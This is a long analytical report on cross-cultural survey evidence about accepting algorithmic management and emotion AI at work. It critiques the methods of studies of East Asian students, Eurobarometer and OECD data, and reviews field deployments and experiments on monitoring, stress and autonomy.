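Most of the "accepting" students in every group were at or just above neutral. Only about one in five Japanese students and fewer than one in seven Chinese or South Korean students were clearly positive. "Less worried" would describe East Asian students more fairly than "trusting", the word in the paper's abstract.

Most Chinese students were on the worried side. The 17-point difference between them and Western students could be due to chance, given how small the groups are. The 39-point difference between Japanese and Western students is too large to be due to chance. Japanese students make up more than half of the East Asian group, so the finding about East Asia largely reflects their answers.

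Japanese students were also the only ones in the survey studying in their home country. The paper notes that foreign students in Japan tend to be anxious about fitting into Japanese workplaces, which it describes as inflexible and paternalistic. A European who expects to work for a Japanese company may fear emotion-reading software there more than they would at home. But Vietnamese students, who were also foreigners, were the second most accepting of the ten largest national groups after the researchers adjusted for other differences, which is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

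Differences in how students answer surveys could add to the gap. If students from one country tend to choose the middle option when they have no firm view, this scoring method makes them look accepting. To rule that out, researchers would need to check that the questions measure the same attitude in the same way in each country, which is called measurement invariance, but 20 Europeans are too few to test this properly.

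### Were the students thinking about emotion AI?

All three attitude questions are about algorithmic management. Some students may still have had emotion AI in mind, since the survey's title mentioned it and the consent form described a project on its ethics. But the researchers gave no definition at first, because they wanted to find out what students already knew. When asked to pick a definition, 45% chose software that attempts to read human emotions, 34% chose software that displays emotions, and 21% chose AI with human consciousness. The researchers counted the first two answers as roughly right, but software can display emotions without being able to read them.

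Far more Americans in the Pew survey opposed software that analyses workers' expressions than opposed AI that evaluates their performance, so it matters whether the students had emotion AI in mind.

The three questions also don't fit together well. Researchers often check this with Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 as people's answers to different questions become more strongly correlated. Alpha was 0.61 here, a little below the usual target of 0.7, but it would have been 0.7 without the autonomy question. If answers to the three questions vary about equally, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.54 between the two questions on managers' use of AI, but an average of only about 0.25 between those two and the autonomy question.

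The score therefore combines two attitudes that can offset each other. A student who agrees with both uses of AI (4 and 4) but is very worried about autonomy (1) gets the same score of 3 as one who is neutral about everything. The researchers kept the autonomy question because they expected cultures to differ on it, which is a good reason to ask it but also to report the answers separately.

### What the statistics can repair

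Mantello and colleagues acknowledge that a convenience sample has limits and that theirs overrepresents East Asia and South-East Asia. They say partial pooling corrects for the uneven numbers.

Partial pooling does make it less likely that 20 Europeans with unusually strong views will produce an extreme regional score by luck. It tends to shrink the gap between Europe and the other regions rather than exaggerate it. Each region also has its own starting score, so a large region can't dominate a small one.

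But partial pooling can't make the 20 Europeans typical of Europe. They had chosen to study in Japan, so they may differ from other Europeans in ways the survey didn't measure, and the model can only adjust for what the students reported about themselves. It also can't separate the effects of a student's culture from those of living abroad, or make up for a question that asked about algorithms rather than emotions.

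The sample is better suited to studying Japan's future graduate workforce. Of the university's 256 international students with job offers in the 2020 academic year, 94 were going to work outside Japan, so most were presumably staying.

### Is Confucianism the explanation?

The paper attributes the results to Confucianism. Japan, South Korea and China have different political systems, so the researchers looked for something else the three had in common. They argue that Confucian cultures put less weight on individual rights and more on harmony, duty and loyalty to the group. They also argue that people in these cultures more readily accept intervention by authorities, whom they see as a source of moral guidance. On this view, a Japanese employee would be less likely than a European to see a manager's software as an intrusion.

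The Vietnamese result fits the Confucian explanation, since Vietnam also has a long Confucian tradition. Central Asia's doesn't, because its starting score is almost the same as East Asia's. With 16 students, that could be chance, but so could Europe's low score. The paper also treats the three East Asian countries as consistent, although the share of students it classes as accepting ranges from 42% to 64%, and Japan and China are further apart than China and the West.

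The bigger problem is that nobody measured Confucian values. A proper test would ask students how far they think people should defer to their superiors, then check whether the answers account for the gap between countries. The existing data would allow a partial test, because if the explanation is right, East Asians should probably differ from Europeans most on the autonomy question. The averaged score doesn't show whether they do.

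*Emotional artificial intelligence and its social and ethical implications in Japan* (Ho, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, repeats the Confucian account and suggests another reason for the Japanese result. Young people in Japan may welcome software in workplace decisions as a reaction against hierarchies dominated by elderly men. The survey results fit both explanations, although the first is based on deference to superiors and the second on a wish to get away from them.

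Popular culture is another possible explanation. The preprint contrasts friendly Japanese characters such as Astro Boy and Doraemon with Western films like Terminator. But it also cites a 2007 study in which Americans were the most positive about robots and Japanese people were more negative.

Acceptance may also come from what employees are used to. Ho interviewed 18 people with experience working for Japanese companies, and most said it was normal for employees to "volunteer" their data, for example by having their video calls recorded. Staff at one transport company thought tracking made the roads safer, but also feared AI monitoring would make them easy to replace. People can put up with a practice for reasons like these without sharing a philosophy about authority.

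### What Japanese adults said about emotion AI itself

The thesis also reports a March 2022 survey of 2,000 Japanese adults that did cover emotion AI at work. Respondents read about call centres that analyse employees' voices and shops that use cameras to check whether staff have "appropriate" facial expressions. They then said whether this would benefit society overall. About 27% were positive, 21% were negative and 53% were neutral.

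This is far from general trust. The result also depends heavily on how neutral answers are counted. If they counted as accepting, as they did for the students, acceptance in the same survey would be 79%.

The sample is much better than the student one, but not ideal. A market research company invited 39,679 people online and received 3,301 responses, according to *Emotional AI in education and toys*, which uses other questions from the same survey. The final 2,000 were split equally between men and women and across age groups from the 20s to the 60s. Ho calls the sample representative, but Japan's population isn't evenly spread across those ages, and more than nine in ten of the people invited didn't respond.

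Older people were less positive. A 60-year-old's estimated score was about 0.28 points lower than a 20-year-old's on the five-point scale, so students may make Japanese opinion look more positive than it is. Income made no detectable difference among the adults, which casts doubt on the income effect in the student survey.

### A second study of the same students?

A companion paper from 2022 can look like independent confirmation. *Emotional AI and Gen Z*, a press release that year from Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University, describes a study of how young people feel about companies and governments using "non-conscious data collection". This means collecting signals that people don't deliberately give, such as heart rate, tone of voice and facial expressions. More than half of respondents were concerned. Men, business students and people with high incomes were more positive, while Muslims,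 Christians and people from South-East Asia were more concerned.

This study and the workplace survey each had 1,015 respondents from 48 countries and eight regions, and the same grant paid for both. Ho's thesis describes only one student survey of that size. The respondents are almost certainly the same people, so the matching results for sex, income and subject don't count as a replication. A student who is relaxed about technology would tend to give relaxed answers to both sets of questions.

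The press release calls the respondents members of Gen Z "worldwide" and doesn't mention that they came from one campus. The university's infographic, *How Gen Z Looks at Emotional Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further and presents cultural values as an influence on Gen Z's attitudes. The press release's evidence is about region and religion, which are at best rough stand-ins for values.

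The companion study's questions are closer to emotion AI than the workplace questions are, because they cover the signals that such software collects. But they concern companies and governments in general, and a person who accepts a music app guessing their mood may not want their manager to do it.

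## Do larger surveys show that some societies accept management by AI more than others?

Large surveys find national differences in attitudes to algorithmic management. In the European Union, the share of people who view digital monitoring at work positively ranges from 14% in Germany to 63% in Malta. But the ranking of countries depends on the question, and attitudes vary more within countries than between them. These surveys cover algorithmic management, or AI and automation in general, and none compares attitudes to emotion AI.

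### Monitoring, rating and firing in 27 countries

The best comparison comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's programme of public opinion surveys. For the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), interviewers questioned 26,415 people across all 27 member states, in their mother tongues, in April and May 2024. They asked how positively or negatively people saw the use of digital technologies, including AI, for eight activities at work:

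| Activity | Positive, EU (%) | Negative, EU (%) | Most positive country (%) | Least positive country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve safety and security | 67 | 25 | Finland, 85 | Romania, 50 |
| Allocate tasks or manage shifts | 49 | 44 | Malta, 73 | France, 35 |
| Collect and store workers' personal data | 44 | 49 | Malta, 67 | France, 24 |
| Gather extra information on applicants | 43 | 50 | Sweden, 68 | France, 27 |
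| Select applicants | 36 | 57 | Malta, 52 | France, 25 |
| Assess performance | 36 | 57 | Malta, 64 | Germany, 23 |
| Monitor workers | 31 | 63 | Malta, 63 | Germany, 14 |
| Fire workers automatically | 16 | 78 | Poland, 33 | Denmark, 2 |

Opinion also varied widely among other countries. Half of Poles and 47% of Latvians and Romanians were positive about monitoring, compared with 17% of Swedes and 19% of Danes and French people. On performance assessment, Cyprus (53%) was closest to Malta, and the Netherlands (25%) and France (26%) were closest to Germany. More than 60% of people in every country opposed automatic dismissal, but 28% of Romanians were positive about it, compared with 3% of Swedes. Interviewers spoke to nearly 1,000 people per country on average, so gaps this wide are very unlikely to be due to chance.

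The wording is broad, though. Interviewers first defined digital technologies to include laptops, smartphones and video calls as well as AI, so people may have taken "monitoring workers" to mean anything from an app for clocking in to software that watches them all day.

### Countries that like AI but not monitoring

In the same survey, Danes were among the most enthusiastic people in the EU about AI at work in general, with 86% holding a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, compared with 48% of Greeks and Portuguese. Whether Denmark seems unusually accepting or unusually resistant therefore depends on whether people are asked about AI at work in general or about automatic dismissal.

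Similarly, whether Sweden or Romania is more accepting depends on how the technology is used. Swedes were much more positive than Romanians about using it for safety (82% against 50%) and much less positive about using it for monitoring (17% against 47%). Support for automatic dismissal was 79 points lower than support for safety uses in Sweden, but only 22 points lower in Romania.

A positive answer also doesn't mean that people want employers to monitor without limits. Across the EU, 72% said that rules limiting the automated monitoring of employees would be important, and the lowest national figure was 59%, in Portugal. In Poland, 50% were positive about monitoring but only 29% considered such limits unimportant, so at least a fifth of Poles were positive about monitoring and didn't consider limits unimportant.

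### What workers in nine countries expect from automation

In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed a January 2024 survey of about 9,000 workers in nine countries by the polling company Ipsos. Amazon, which has an interest in automation, sponsored the survey, but the researchers designed it and say they worked independently. More than half of the workers were American, and about 500 came from each of the other eight countries.

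Workers rated how new technology and automation affect different aspects of their own work. The table shows the percentage who saw a benefit minus the percentage who saw harm, so a score of +10 could mean that 40% saw a benefit and 30% saw harm:

| Country | Control over one's work | Pay | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | +23 | +4 | +1 |
| France | +16 | +5 | +9 |
| Germany | +20 | +10 | +11 |
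| Italy | +40 | +18 | +14 |
| Japan | +16 | +7 | +2 |
| Poland | +25 | +17 | +49 |
| Spain | +30 | +13 | +20 |
| United Kingdom | +19 | +3 | +1 |
| United States | +14 | −1 | −5 |

Americans were the most pessimistic on all three. Poland's score for job security is so far above the others that it may be a mistake, but Poles were also more positive than most about pay, which fits their answers to Eurobarometer.

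German workers were fairly optimistic about automation, even though Germans were the least positive people in the EU about monitoring. These attitudes are compatible because a machine that lifts heavy boxes affects workers differently from software that reports on them. A survey about automation therefore can't substitute for one about algorithmic management, much less one about emotion AI.

The survey also included an experiment with an imaginary technology called Alpha. Telling workers they could give input on how to use Alpha didn't make them more positive about it. Offering them a bonus if Alpha raised their productivity made them more positive, but only by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single sentence about having a say is a weak test, since workers may not believe anybody would listen.

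### Who were the 23% and the 29%?

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite two figures that look like international evidence from workers: 23% said their job satisfaction had suffered, and 29% felt uncomfortable with monitoring. The numbers come straight after adoption rates for the United States and Europe, so readers could easily assume that American and European workers gave these answers. The review doesn't say who did. It credits the figures jointly to a 2025 OECD paper and a 2019 report, written in Norwegian, on control and monitoring at work.

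The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on its own survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Managers can describe problems they have seen, but they aren't a good source on how uncomfortable their staff feel. The two percentages may well describe Norwegian workers in 2019. Until someone traces their source, they shouldn't count as evidence about workers across several countries.

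Nearly two-thirds of managers using algorithmic management had at least one concern about it. The most common were unclear responsibility for wrong decisions (28%), not being able to follow the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). American managers were the most likely to report concerns, but they also commonly believed that the software reduced bias, a view less common in Europe and Japan.

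Managers in every country surveyed named cost as the main reason their firms hadn't adopted these tools. Staff resistance came second in the five countries outside the United States, including Japan, which casts some doubt on the idea that Japanese workers readily accept management software. However, the answers about resistance reflect what managers believe about their staff, or perhaps a convenient excuse.

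The OECD survey came closest to covering emotion AI. Its list of 15 tools included software that monitors "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails" and software that monitors fatigue or alertness. But its respondents were managers, who reported whether their firms provided these tools, so it didn't measure whether workers minded them.

The OECD has also surveyed workers. TUAC (2023), the trade union committee that advises the OECD, reports that three in five workers worried about AI replacing their jobs within ten years, and two in five workers in finance and manufacturing feared it would lower their wages. Workers can have these fears about jobs and pay without objecting to being managed by software.

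### Fear and trust beyond the richest countries

A study of 20 countries found a different pattern. Researchers asked more than 10,000 people how afraid they would be of AI taking over six occupations: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious leader and journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, with Germany in between, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*.

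Respondents also rated how much each job requires qualities such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how well AI could imitate them. They feared AI more in jobs where they saw a bigger gap between what the job requires and what AI could do. AI judges were the most feared in nearly every country and AI journalists the least.

Managers were only one of the six occupations, so a country's average depends mostly on feelings about AI in courts, hospitals and other settings. The study also asked about AI replacing a manager, whereas most algorithmic management leaves a human manager in place. Low fear in Japan is therefore consistent with the student survey but only weakly supports it.

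The largest recent study of trust in AI is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. A person can trust a chatbot to draft a letter and still fear an AI judge, so this result is compatible with the high level of fear that the Max Planck study found in India.

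*From tool to teammate* (Ofosu-Ampong and Renner-Micah, 2026) concludes that culture makes no difference to whether people accept AI as a co-worker. In its survey of 858 professionals in 80 countries, 84% accepted it, with no significant difference between men and women or between continents.

The sample can't support such a broad conclusion. All of the respondents worked in international development or for intergovernmental agencies, so they shared a professional culture, and they volunteered through mailing lists and professional networks. About 76% were from Africa and only 31 people were from Europe. One person was from Japan, two were from China, and two were from the United States. Acceptance also differed by continent, with 68% of the Europeans accepting AI as a co-worker, compared with 85% of the Africans.

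The paper's statistics also have problems. The reported p-value for continents is 0.612, meaning that differences this large would be common if continent had no effect. Running the standard test on the paper's counts gives about 0.09. That is still above the usual 0.05 threshold, and several groups are too small for the test to be reliable, but 0.09 is much weaker evidence than 0.612 that continents don't differ.

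The paper contains a bigger error about experience with AI. It reports no significant link between using AI at work and accepting it (p = 0.171), but 92% of the 626 users accepted it, compared with 66% of the 188 non-users. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance in groups of this size.

A survey about AI co-workers doesn't measure how people feel about AI managers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development mentions earlier research in which people reacted more negatively to AI managers than to AI co-workers or tools.

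### When the same question measures different things

Large surveys need measurement invariance too, or their questions may not measure the same attitude in every country. Suppose a survey asks about monitoring, performance ratings and scheduling, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and averages the answers. A worker in country A and a worker in country B are equally wary, and both should answer 2 to everything. But the word for "monitoring" in B's language can also mean looking after someone, so the worker in B answers 3 to that question:

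Country A: (2 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2.00

Country B: (2 + 2 + 3) / 3 ≈ 2.33

If everyone in B reads the word this way, B will look a third of a point more accepting than A, even though workers in both feel the same. A larger sample won't remove this false gap; it will only make the estimate of it more precise.

Statisticians usually test for this in three steps. They check whether the same questions group together in each country, then whether a change in attitude moves each answer by the same amount in each country. Finally, they check whether people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. The example fails at the last step. Researchers could still compare how accepting individual workers within B are, but they could not compare B's average with A's.

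These tests need several questions about one attitude, so nobody can run them on Eurobarometer's monitoring question alone. A single measure of "acceptance" that combined all eight activities would probably fail them. Romanians were less positive than Swedes about safety but more positive about dismissal. One attitude, measured the same way in both countries, couldn't produce both results.

People also differ in how they use rating scales regardless of the question, a tendency called response style. Some groups choose the middle option more often, and others tend to agree with any statement. In the nine-country survey, only 19% of Japanese workers counted as satisfied with their jobs, compared with at least 42% in every other country. Japanese workers were also the least likely to call pay, safety, autonomy or career growth important to enjoying their work. They may be unhappy and hard to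 please, or they may just avoid the top of the scale. Armstrong and colleagues warn that response patterns vary by country and advise comparing answers within countries.

A habit of choosing the middle of the scale would make Japanese students look relaxed about AI in the student survey, which counted neutral scores as accepting, but would make Japanese workers look dissatisfied in the nine-country survey, which counted only 4 or 5 out of 5 as satisfied. Japan looks ordinary in the automation table, where a middle answer counts as neither benefit nor harm.

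Response style can't explain everything in Eurobarometer, whose scale had no middle option. A habit of answering positively would have raised Romania's figures for every activity, including safety, where Romania came last. But if many people had no real opinion and answered more or less at random, all eight figures would be closer together, as they are in Romania. Researchers could test for this by asking the same people again a few weeks later. They could test for a preference for the middle by adding questions on unrelated subjects, such as food or sport, and checking whether the same people choose the middle on those too.

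### Why might attitudes differ?

If collectivist values make people accept algorithmic management, acceptance should be higher in collectivist countries and among the more collectivist people within each country. Low fear of AI in China and Japan fits this. But people in India and Saudi Arabia were as fearful as Americans, or nearly so, even though researchers usually class both countries as more collectivist than the United States.

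*Culturally-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Lammert, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured people's values, which the student survey with the Confucian explanation did not. Among 200 AI researchers, those in China accepted AI more than those in Germany did. The Chinese researchers also put more weight on conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition, and on self-enhancement, which covers personal success and power. Only the emphasis on conservation fits the collectivist account. A useful next step would be to compare Chinese and German workers who have the same values, because any remaining difference in acceptance would need another explanation.

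Within countries, trust explains workers' attitudes well. In the nine-country survey, more trusting workers and workers who felt valued by their employer saw more benefit in automation, and in the American vignettes, trust in the employer was among the best predictors of comfort with emotion AI. The pattern seems to reverse between countries. Denmark, Sweden and Finland usually rank among the most trusting societies in Europe, but their people strongly reject automatic dismissal, and Danes and Swedes are among the least positive about monitoring. People who are used to being trusted may find monitoring insulting.

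Surveys could separate these effects by asking about trust in employers, courts and regulators individually. A vignette experiment could then vary whether an independent regulator checks the employer's software. If trust in institutions matters, these checks should do more to reassure people who trust regulators than people who don't.

People in some poorer countries are more accepting, but the pattern isn't consistent. Poland, Romania and Latvia are poorer than Germany, Sweden and Denmark, and more positive about monitoring. Greece is poorer too, but only 28% of Greeks were positive about employers collecting workers' data, compared with 58% of people in the Netherlands. Across the EU, people who struggled to pay their bills most of the time were the least positive about every activity except automatic dismissal, so being short of money doesn't seem to make people more accepting. If national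 wealth matters, it may be because people in fast-growing economies associate new technology with rising living standards.

Following countries over time would test that idea better. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of people who thought digital technology was good for the economy fell in all 27 EU countries, by 20 percentage points in Poland and 3 in Slovenia. But AI and the wording of the question both changed in those years, so it is hard to tell what caused the fall.

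Strong labour protection could make workers either more or less accepting of management by AI. Workers who are hard to fire have less to fear from a bad score, but they may also expect more privacy and be quicker to notice when they lose it. To test the first possibility, Armstrong and colleagues grouped France, Germany, Italy and Spain as countries with strong safety nets. Workers there were more optimistic about job security than workers in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. But after the researchers accounted for differences in jobs, trust and other factors, living in one of the four countries changed workers' overall view of automation by only 0.003 points on a five-point scale. Because that measure averaged five aspects of work, it could have missed an effect on optimism about job security alone.

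The researchers predicted that workers in countries with weak safety nets would be more optimistic about safety and career growth. They list this prediction as supported, but in the result they cite, workers in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States were slightly more pessimistic overall, by 0.06 points.

Protection may depend more on what happens in each workplace than on national law. In a Finnish survey described by FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, researchers concluded that algorithmic management need not harm workers if employers explain how they use it. Fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with what their employer had told them or felt able to influence decisions. Researchers could isolate the effect of protection, while holding national culture roughly constant, by comparing similar workplaces in one country with and without a union agreement on monitoring,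 or by surveying workers before and after a change in the law.

There is also some evidence that acceptance is higher where people have more experience with the technology. Eurobarometer asked people whether their current or most recent workplace had ever used digital technologies to assess workers' performance. Yes answers were most common in Romania (36%), Cyprus (31%) and Malta (28%), and least common in Germany, the Netherlands and Lithuania (13% each). People in Malta and Cyprus were also the most positive about such assessment, and people in Germany and the Netherlands were the least positive. People may get used to the technology, or employers may avoid introducing it where staff would object.

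The United States and Japan don't fit a pattern of greater acceptance where management by AI is more common. About 90% of American firms in the OECD survey used algorithmic management, compared with 40% of Japanese firms, but Americans were among the most fearful of AI in the Max Planck study and Japanese people among the least. People's experiences probably matter too. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools at work* (2025) describes largely positive experiences with AI tools, but notes that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress. Surveying the same workers before and after their employer introduces a system would show whether experience changes attitudes or whether more accepting workers end up with more of the technology.

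Surveying more people in the same countries won't show which explanation is right, because the explanations overlap. The Nordic countries are rich, trusting, individualist and heavily unionised, so low acceptance there fits almost any theory. Researchers would learn more from countries where these traits don't all occur together, such as rich countries with weak unions or poorer ones with strong labour protection. They would also need to measure each person's values, trust, income and exposure rather than infer them from nationality.

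### How much depends on the country?

Eurobarometer's published figures put a ceiling on how much of the disagreement about monitoring could come from national differences. Across the EU, 31% of people were positive, and every country was between 14% and 63%. National differences would matter most if every country were exactly like Germany or exactly like Malta, in a mix that still averaged 31%. In that extreme case, the share of the variation in answers that lies between countries would be:

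(0.63 − 0.31) × (0.31 − 0.14) / (0.31 × 0.69) ≈ 0.25

The top line is the variance between countries in the extreme case, and the bottom line is the total variance when each person is counted as either positive or not. At least three-quarters of the variation must therefore be between people in the same country. The true share is higher, because most countries fall between Germany and Malta. By the same calculation, differences between countries account for at most about 16% of the variation for performance assessment and 18% for automatic dismissal.

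Differences between groups of people can be nearly as large as those between countries. For allocating tasks and managing shifts, the share of positive answers differed by 38 points between Malta and France, by 27 points between people who knew how their employer used digital technologies and people who didn't (63% against 36%), and by 22 points between those aged 15 to 24 and those over 55. Some of these differences overlap, since managers are more likely than manual workers to know what their employer uses.

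The nine-country survey shows the same thing for job security. Spain scored 25 points higher than the United States. Within the United States, Hispanic workers without a college degree scored +15 and white workers without one scored −8, a gap of 23 points. Across the whole sample, office workers who did a lot of routine work scored +25 if they also often solved complex problems, and −5 if they didn't. That 30-point gap is wider than the one between Spain and the United States.

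## What happens when employers use it?

Most workers seem to go along with software that monitors or manages them, including kinds that people say in surveys they oppose. This doesn't prove that they accept it, because some are afraid to refuse, some don't know the software is there, and some find ways round it. The best experiments on how people react also tested electronic monitoring or algorithmic management, and none of those described below put emotion AI into a real workplace.

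### Friendliness scores in fast food

Fortune's *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026) describes a trial in 500 US restaurants, where staff wear headsets with a voice assistant called Patty. Patty tells employees how to make menu items and warns the manager when the drinks machine is low. The system can also track how often employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers.

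HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* reports that the chain asked franchisees and customers how to define friendliness, and that managers can ask Patty, its AI assistant, how their restaurant is scoring. The system counts polite words, which isn't emotion AI, because a furious employee can say "thank you" as often as a happy one. But the company's chief digital officer said it was also working on ways to capture the tone of conversations, which would bring the system much closer to emotion AI.

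Burger King says the feature is for coaching and isn't designed to grade individuals, according to eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness*. Managers see combined figures for the restaurant, but on a quiet shift with one person taking orders, those figures describe that person alone. The company planned to have the wider software platform in all its US restaurants by the end of 2026. These details describe what the system is meant to do and give little evidence of how crews behave when it monitors their speech.

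Other chains use similar tools. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) mentions one app that judges how warmly workers greet customers and another that times how quickly they walk to and from their cars.

Domino's is an example of how scores can affect workers' jobs, although its app tracks driving rather than feelings. Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, reports that many drivers must keep an app called Drivosity open for the whole shift, and that it scores their trips from 1 to 100. Managers reprimand drivers who fall below 85. Too many low scores can lock drivers out of the app, which prevents them from working. "Drivosity can effectively fire people," one Texas worker said. An employer could attach the same penalties to a friendliness score without changing the software that produces it.

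Automated feedback systems in call centres increasingly guide agents' tone of voice during calls (Cheon and Erickson, 2025, *Fulfillment of the Work Games*). The best evidence on how agents respond is still a handful of interviews, such as the one with the worker who had to sign a consent form to keep his job.

### Thirty months of faces in a Chinese office

*WELD* (Sun, 2026) describes a much more detailed record from a technology research and development organisation in China. It contains 733,780 readings from the faces of 49 workers, collected between November 2021 and May 2024. Four ceiling cameras, part of the office's existing security system, covered about 60 desks. Software checked each visible face at most once every ten seconds and estimated the probability of each of seven expressions, including happy, angry and neutral.

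The organisation was running the system as a wellbeing programme before the research began. It told staff about the programme when they joined and again every January, and said it could use the data for internal management as well as research. Workers who took part in the study gave written consent, which they renewed each year and could withdraw. Sun writes that nobody had to sign to keep their job and that people who refused suffered no consequences, although a ceiling camera could still film them even if their data was left out of the study.

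Sun acknowledges that the staff may not have consented entirely freely, because their employer had power over them. The study also left out each new worker's first four weeks, when they had the most reason to worry about keeping the job.

Two trained raters looked at 1,000 frames to check the labels, and the software agreed with them on 88.2%. Sun didn't ask the workers how they felt, because the system was designed to work without surveys. The check therefore compares the software's labels only with how faces looked to observers, and the data can't show what the workers felt or what they thought of the cameras. Fourteen of the 22 people with the most data had left by the end, but there was no similar office without cameras for comparison.

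The software's average probability for "angry" was also high, at 0.194, about four times the usual figure for two widely used photo collections. The highest readings came from people with downturned mouths or thick eyebrows. Sun concludes that a model trained on Western faces was misreading neutral Asian ones. That may be right, but the share of angry faces in a photo collection is a poor guide to how often people look angry in an office. Sun also describes the model as fine-tuned on Asian faces in one part of the paper and as trained on Western data in another.

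An employer might hope to use readings like these to predict who will quit. Sun tried this with 27 workers, using each person's first 30 days of data. Given one worker who left and one who stayed, the best model identified the one who left about 79% of the time. But it had mostly picked up differences in how long people had been in the study. When Sun reanalysed the data to account for this, the figure fell to 52%, barely better than chance.

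The office's measured mood also depended on the software version. An upgrade in 2023 accounted for 7.6% of the variation in measured daily mood, more than twice as much as the day of the week. A manager who didn't know about the upgrade could have mistaken its effect for a change in morale.

### What monitoring does to stress and performance

For electronic monitoring in general, there are decades of studies to draw on. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, combined 70 samples in a meta-analysis. The table shows how strongly monitoring correlated with each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

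| Outcome | All studies | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | – | – |

Counterproductive behaviour includes working less than agreed, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. Only one laboratory study measured it, which is too few for a comparison.

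These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff, and half of all staff report high stress. A correlation of 0.11 would then mean that about 55% of the monitored workers and 45% of the others were highly stressed. The average effect on performance, the main reason employers give for monitoring, was close to zero.

The effect of monitoring on stress varied widely between studies. Based on Siegel and colleagues' estimate of that variation, the true correlation between monitoring and stress could be anywhere from about −0.24 in some workplaces to 0.46 in others. Monitoring may make some jobs much more stressful and others slightly less so.

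It is hard to say whether monitoring causes stress, because field studies found more stress among monitored workers but laboratory studies found no effect. Nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, so they can show cause and effect, but they may have found no effect because they were short and had no consequences for anyone's job. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Only three of the field studies were experiments. Employers may monitor jobs that are already stressful, such as call-centre work, which would produce a correlation even if monitoring did no harm.

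The causation behind the link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour could also run in either direction. Workers may misbehave because they resent the monitoring, or employers may monitor them because they misbehave.

Monitoring was more strongly linked to stress and lower job satisfaction when the system gave workers feedback. With feedback, its correlation was 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 without it. This is a bad sign for voice coaching, which gives feedback all day. Performance targets were also linked to lower satisfaction, though they can improve performance. In one field experiment, airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a target to meet.

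Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and most are American. The researchers' search terms covered smartphones and wearables but didn't mention emotion. The results are therefore a starting point for understanding emotion AI, which might be more stressful because workers can't stop having feelings the way they can put down a scanner.

### Does it matter whether a person or an algorithm is watching?

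Meta-analyses like this one compare monitoring with no monitoring. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments in the United States on whether people react differently to being watched by an algorithm than by a person.

In the first study, 107 people each recalled one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. In the second, 157 students met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park. Some met a research assistant who would be checking on them, while others saw an account in the meeting called "AI Technology Feed", which the researchers ran themselves without any AI. After three minutes, the assistant or the account told the students they weren't coming up with enough ideas. They then worked alone on attractions for the park for five minutes.

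The third experiment repeated this with 117 people and made the two conditions more alike by using written messages and a silent Zoom account in both. In the fourth, 814 people imagined selling by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. The researchers told half of them that the purpose was to evaluate their performance, and the other half that it was to help them develop through feedback.

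| Experiment | Measure | Algorithm | Person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memories | Autonomy (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.32 | −0.32 |
| 1. Memories | Wish to resist (1–7) | 3.54 | 2.93 | 0.31 |
| 2. Theme park | Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% | 0.31 |
| 2. Theme park | Ideas produced | 6.07 | 8.37 | −0.52 |
| 3. Theme park, repeated | Autonomy (1–7) | 3.91 | 4.61 | −0.70 |
| 3. Theme park, repeated | Criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% | 0.25 |
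| 3. Theme park, repeated | Ideas produced | 6.18 | 7.74 | −0.43 |
| 4. Sales calls, evaluation | Autonomy (1–7) | 2.49 | 2.85 | −0.30 |
| 4. Sales calls, evaluation | Intention to quit (1–7) | 5.20 | 4.92 | 0.18 |
| 4. Sales calls, development | Autonomy (1–7) | 3.18 | 3.03 | 0.13 |
| 4. Sales calls, development | Intention to quit (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.55 | −0.13 |

The effect size is a correlation in the two criticism rows and the difference divided by the standard deviation in the other rows. In the second experiment, students produced about half a standard deviation fewer ideas, or 27% fewer, when they thought AI was watching. The drop was 20% in the repeat.

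Schlund and Zitek interpret both the complaints and the lower number of ideas as resistance. That is a fair interpretation of the complaints, but it is less certain for the ideas. In the third experiment, people who felt less autonomy criticised the monitoring more, but autonomy didn't explain why people monitored by the "AI" had fewer ideas. They may have been distracted or discouraged. Everyone was monitored, so the results can't show whether the "AI" lowered output or the research assistant raised it.

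Even the people who remembered being watched by AI rated their wish to resist at 3.54 on average, slightly below the scale's neutral point of 4.

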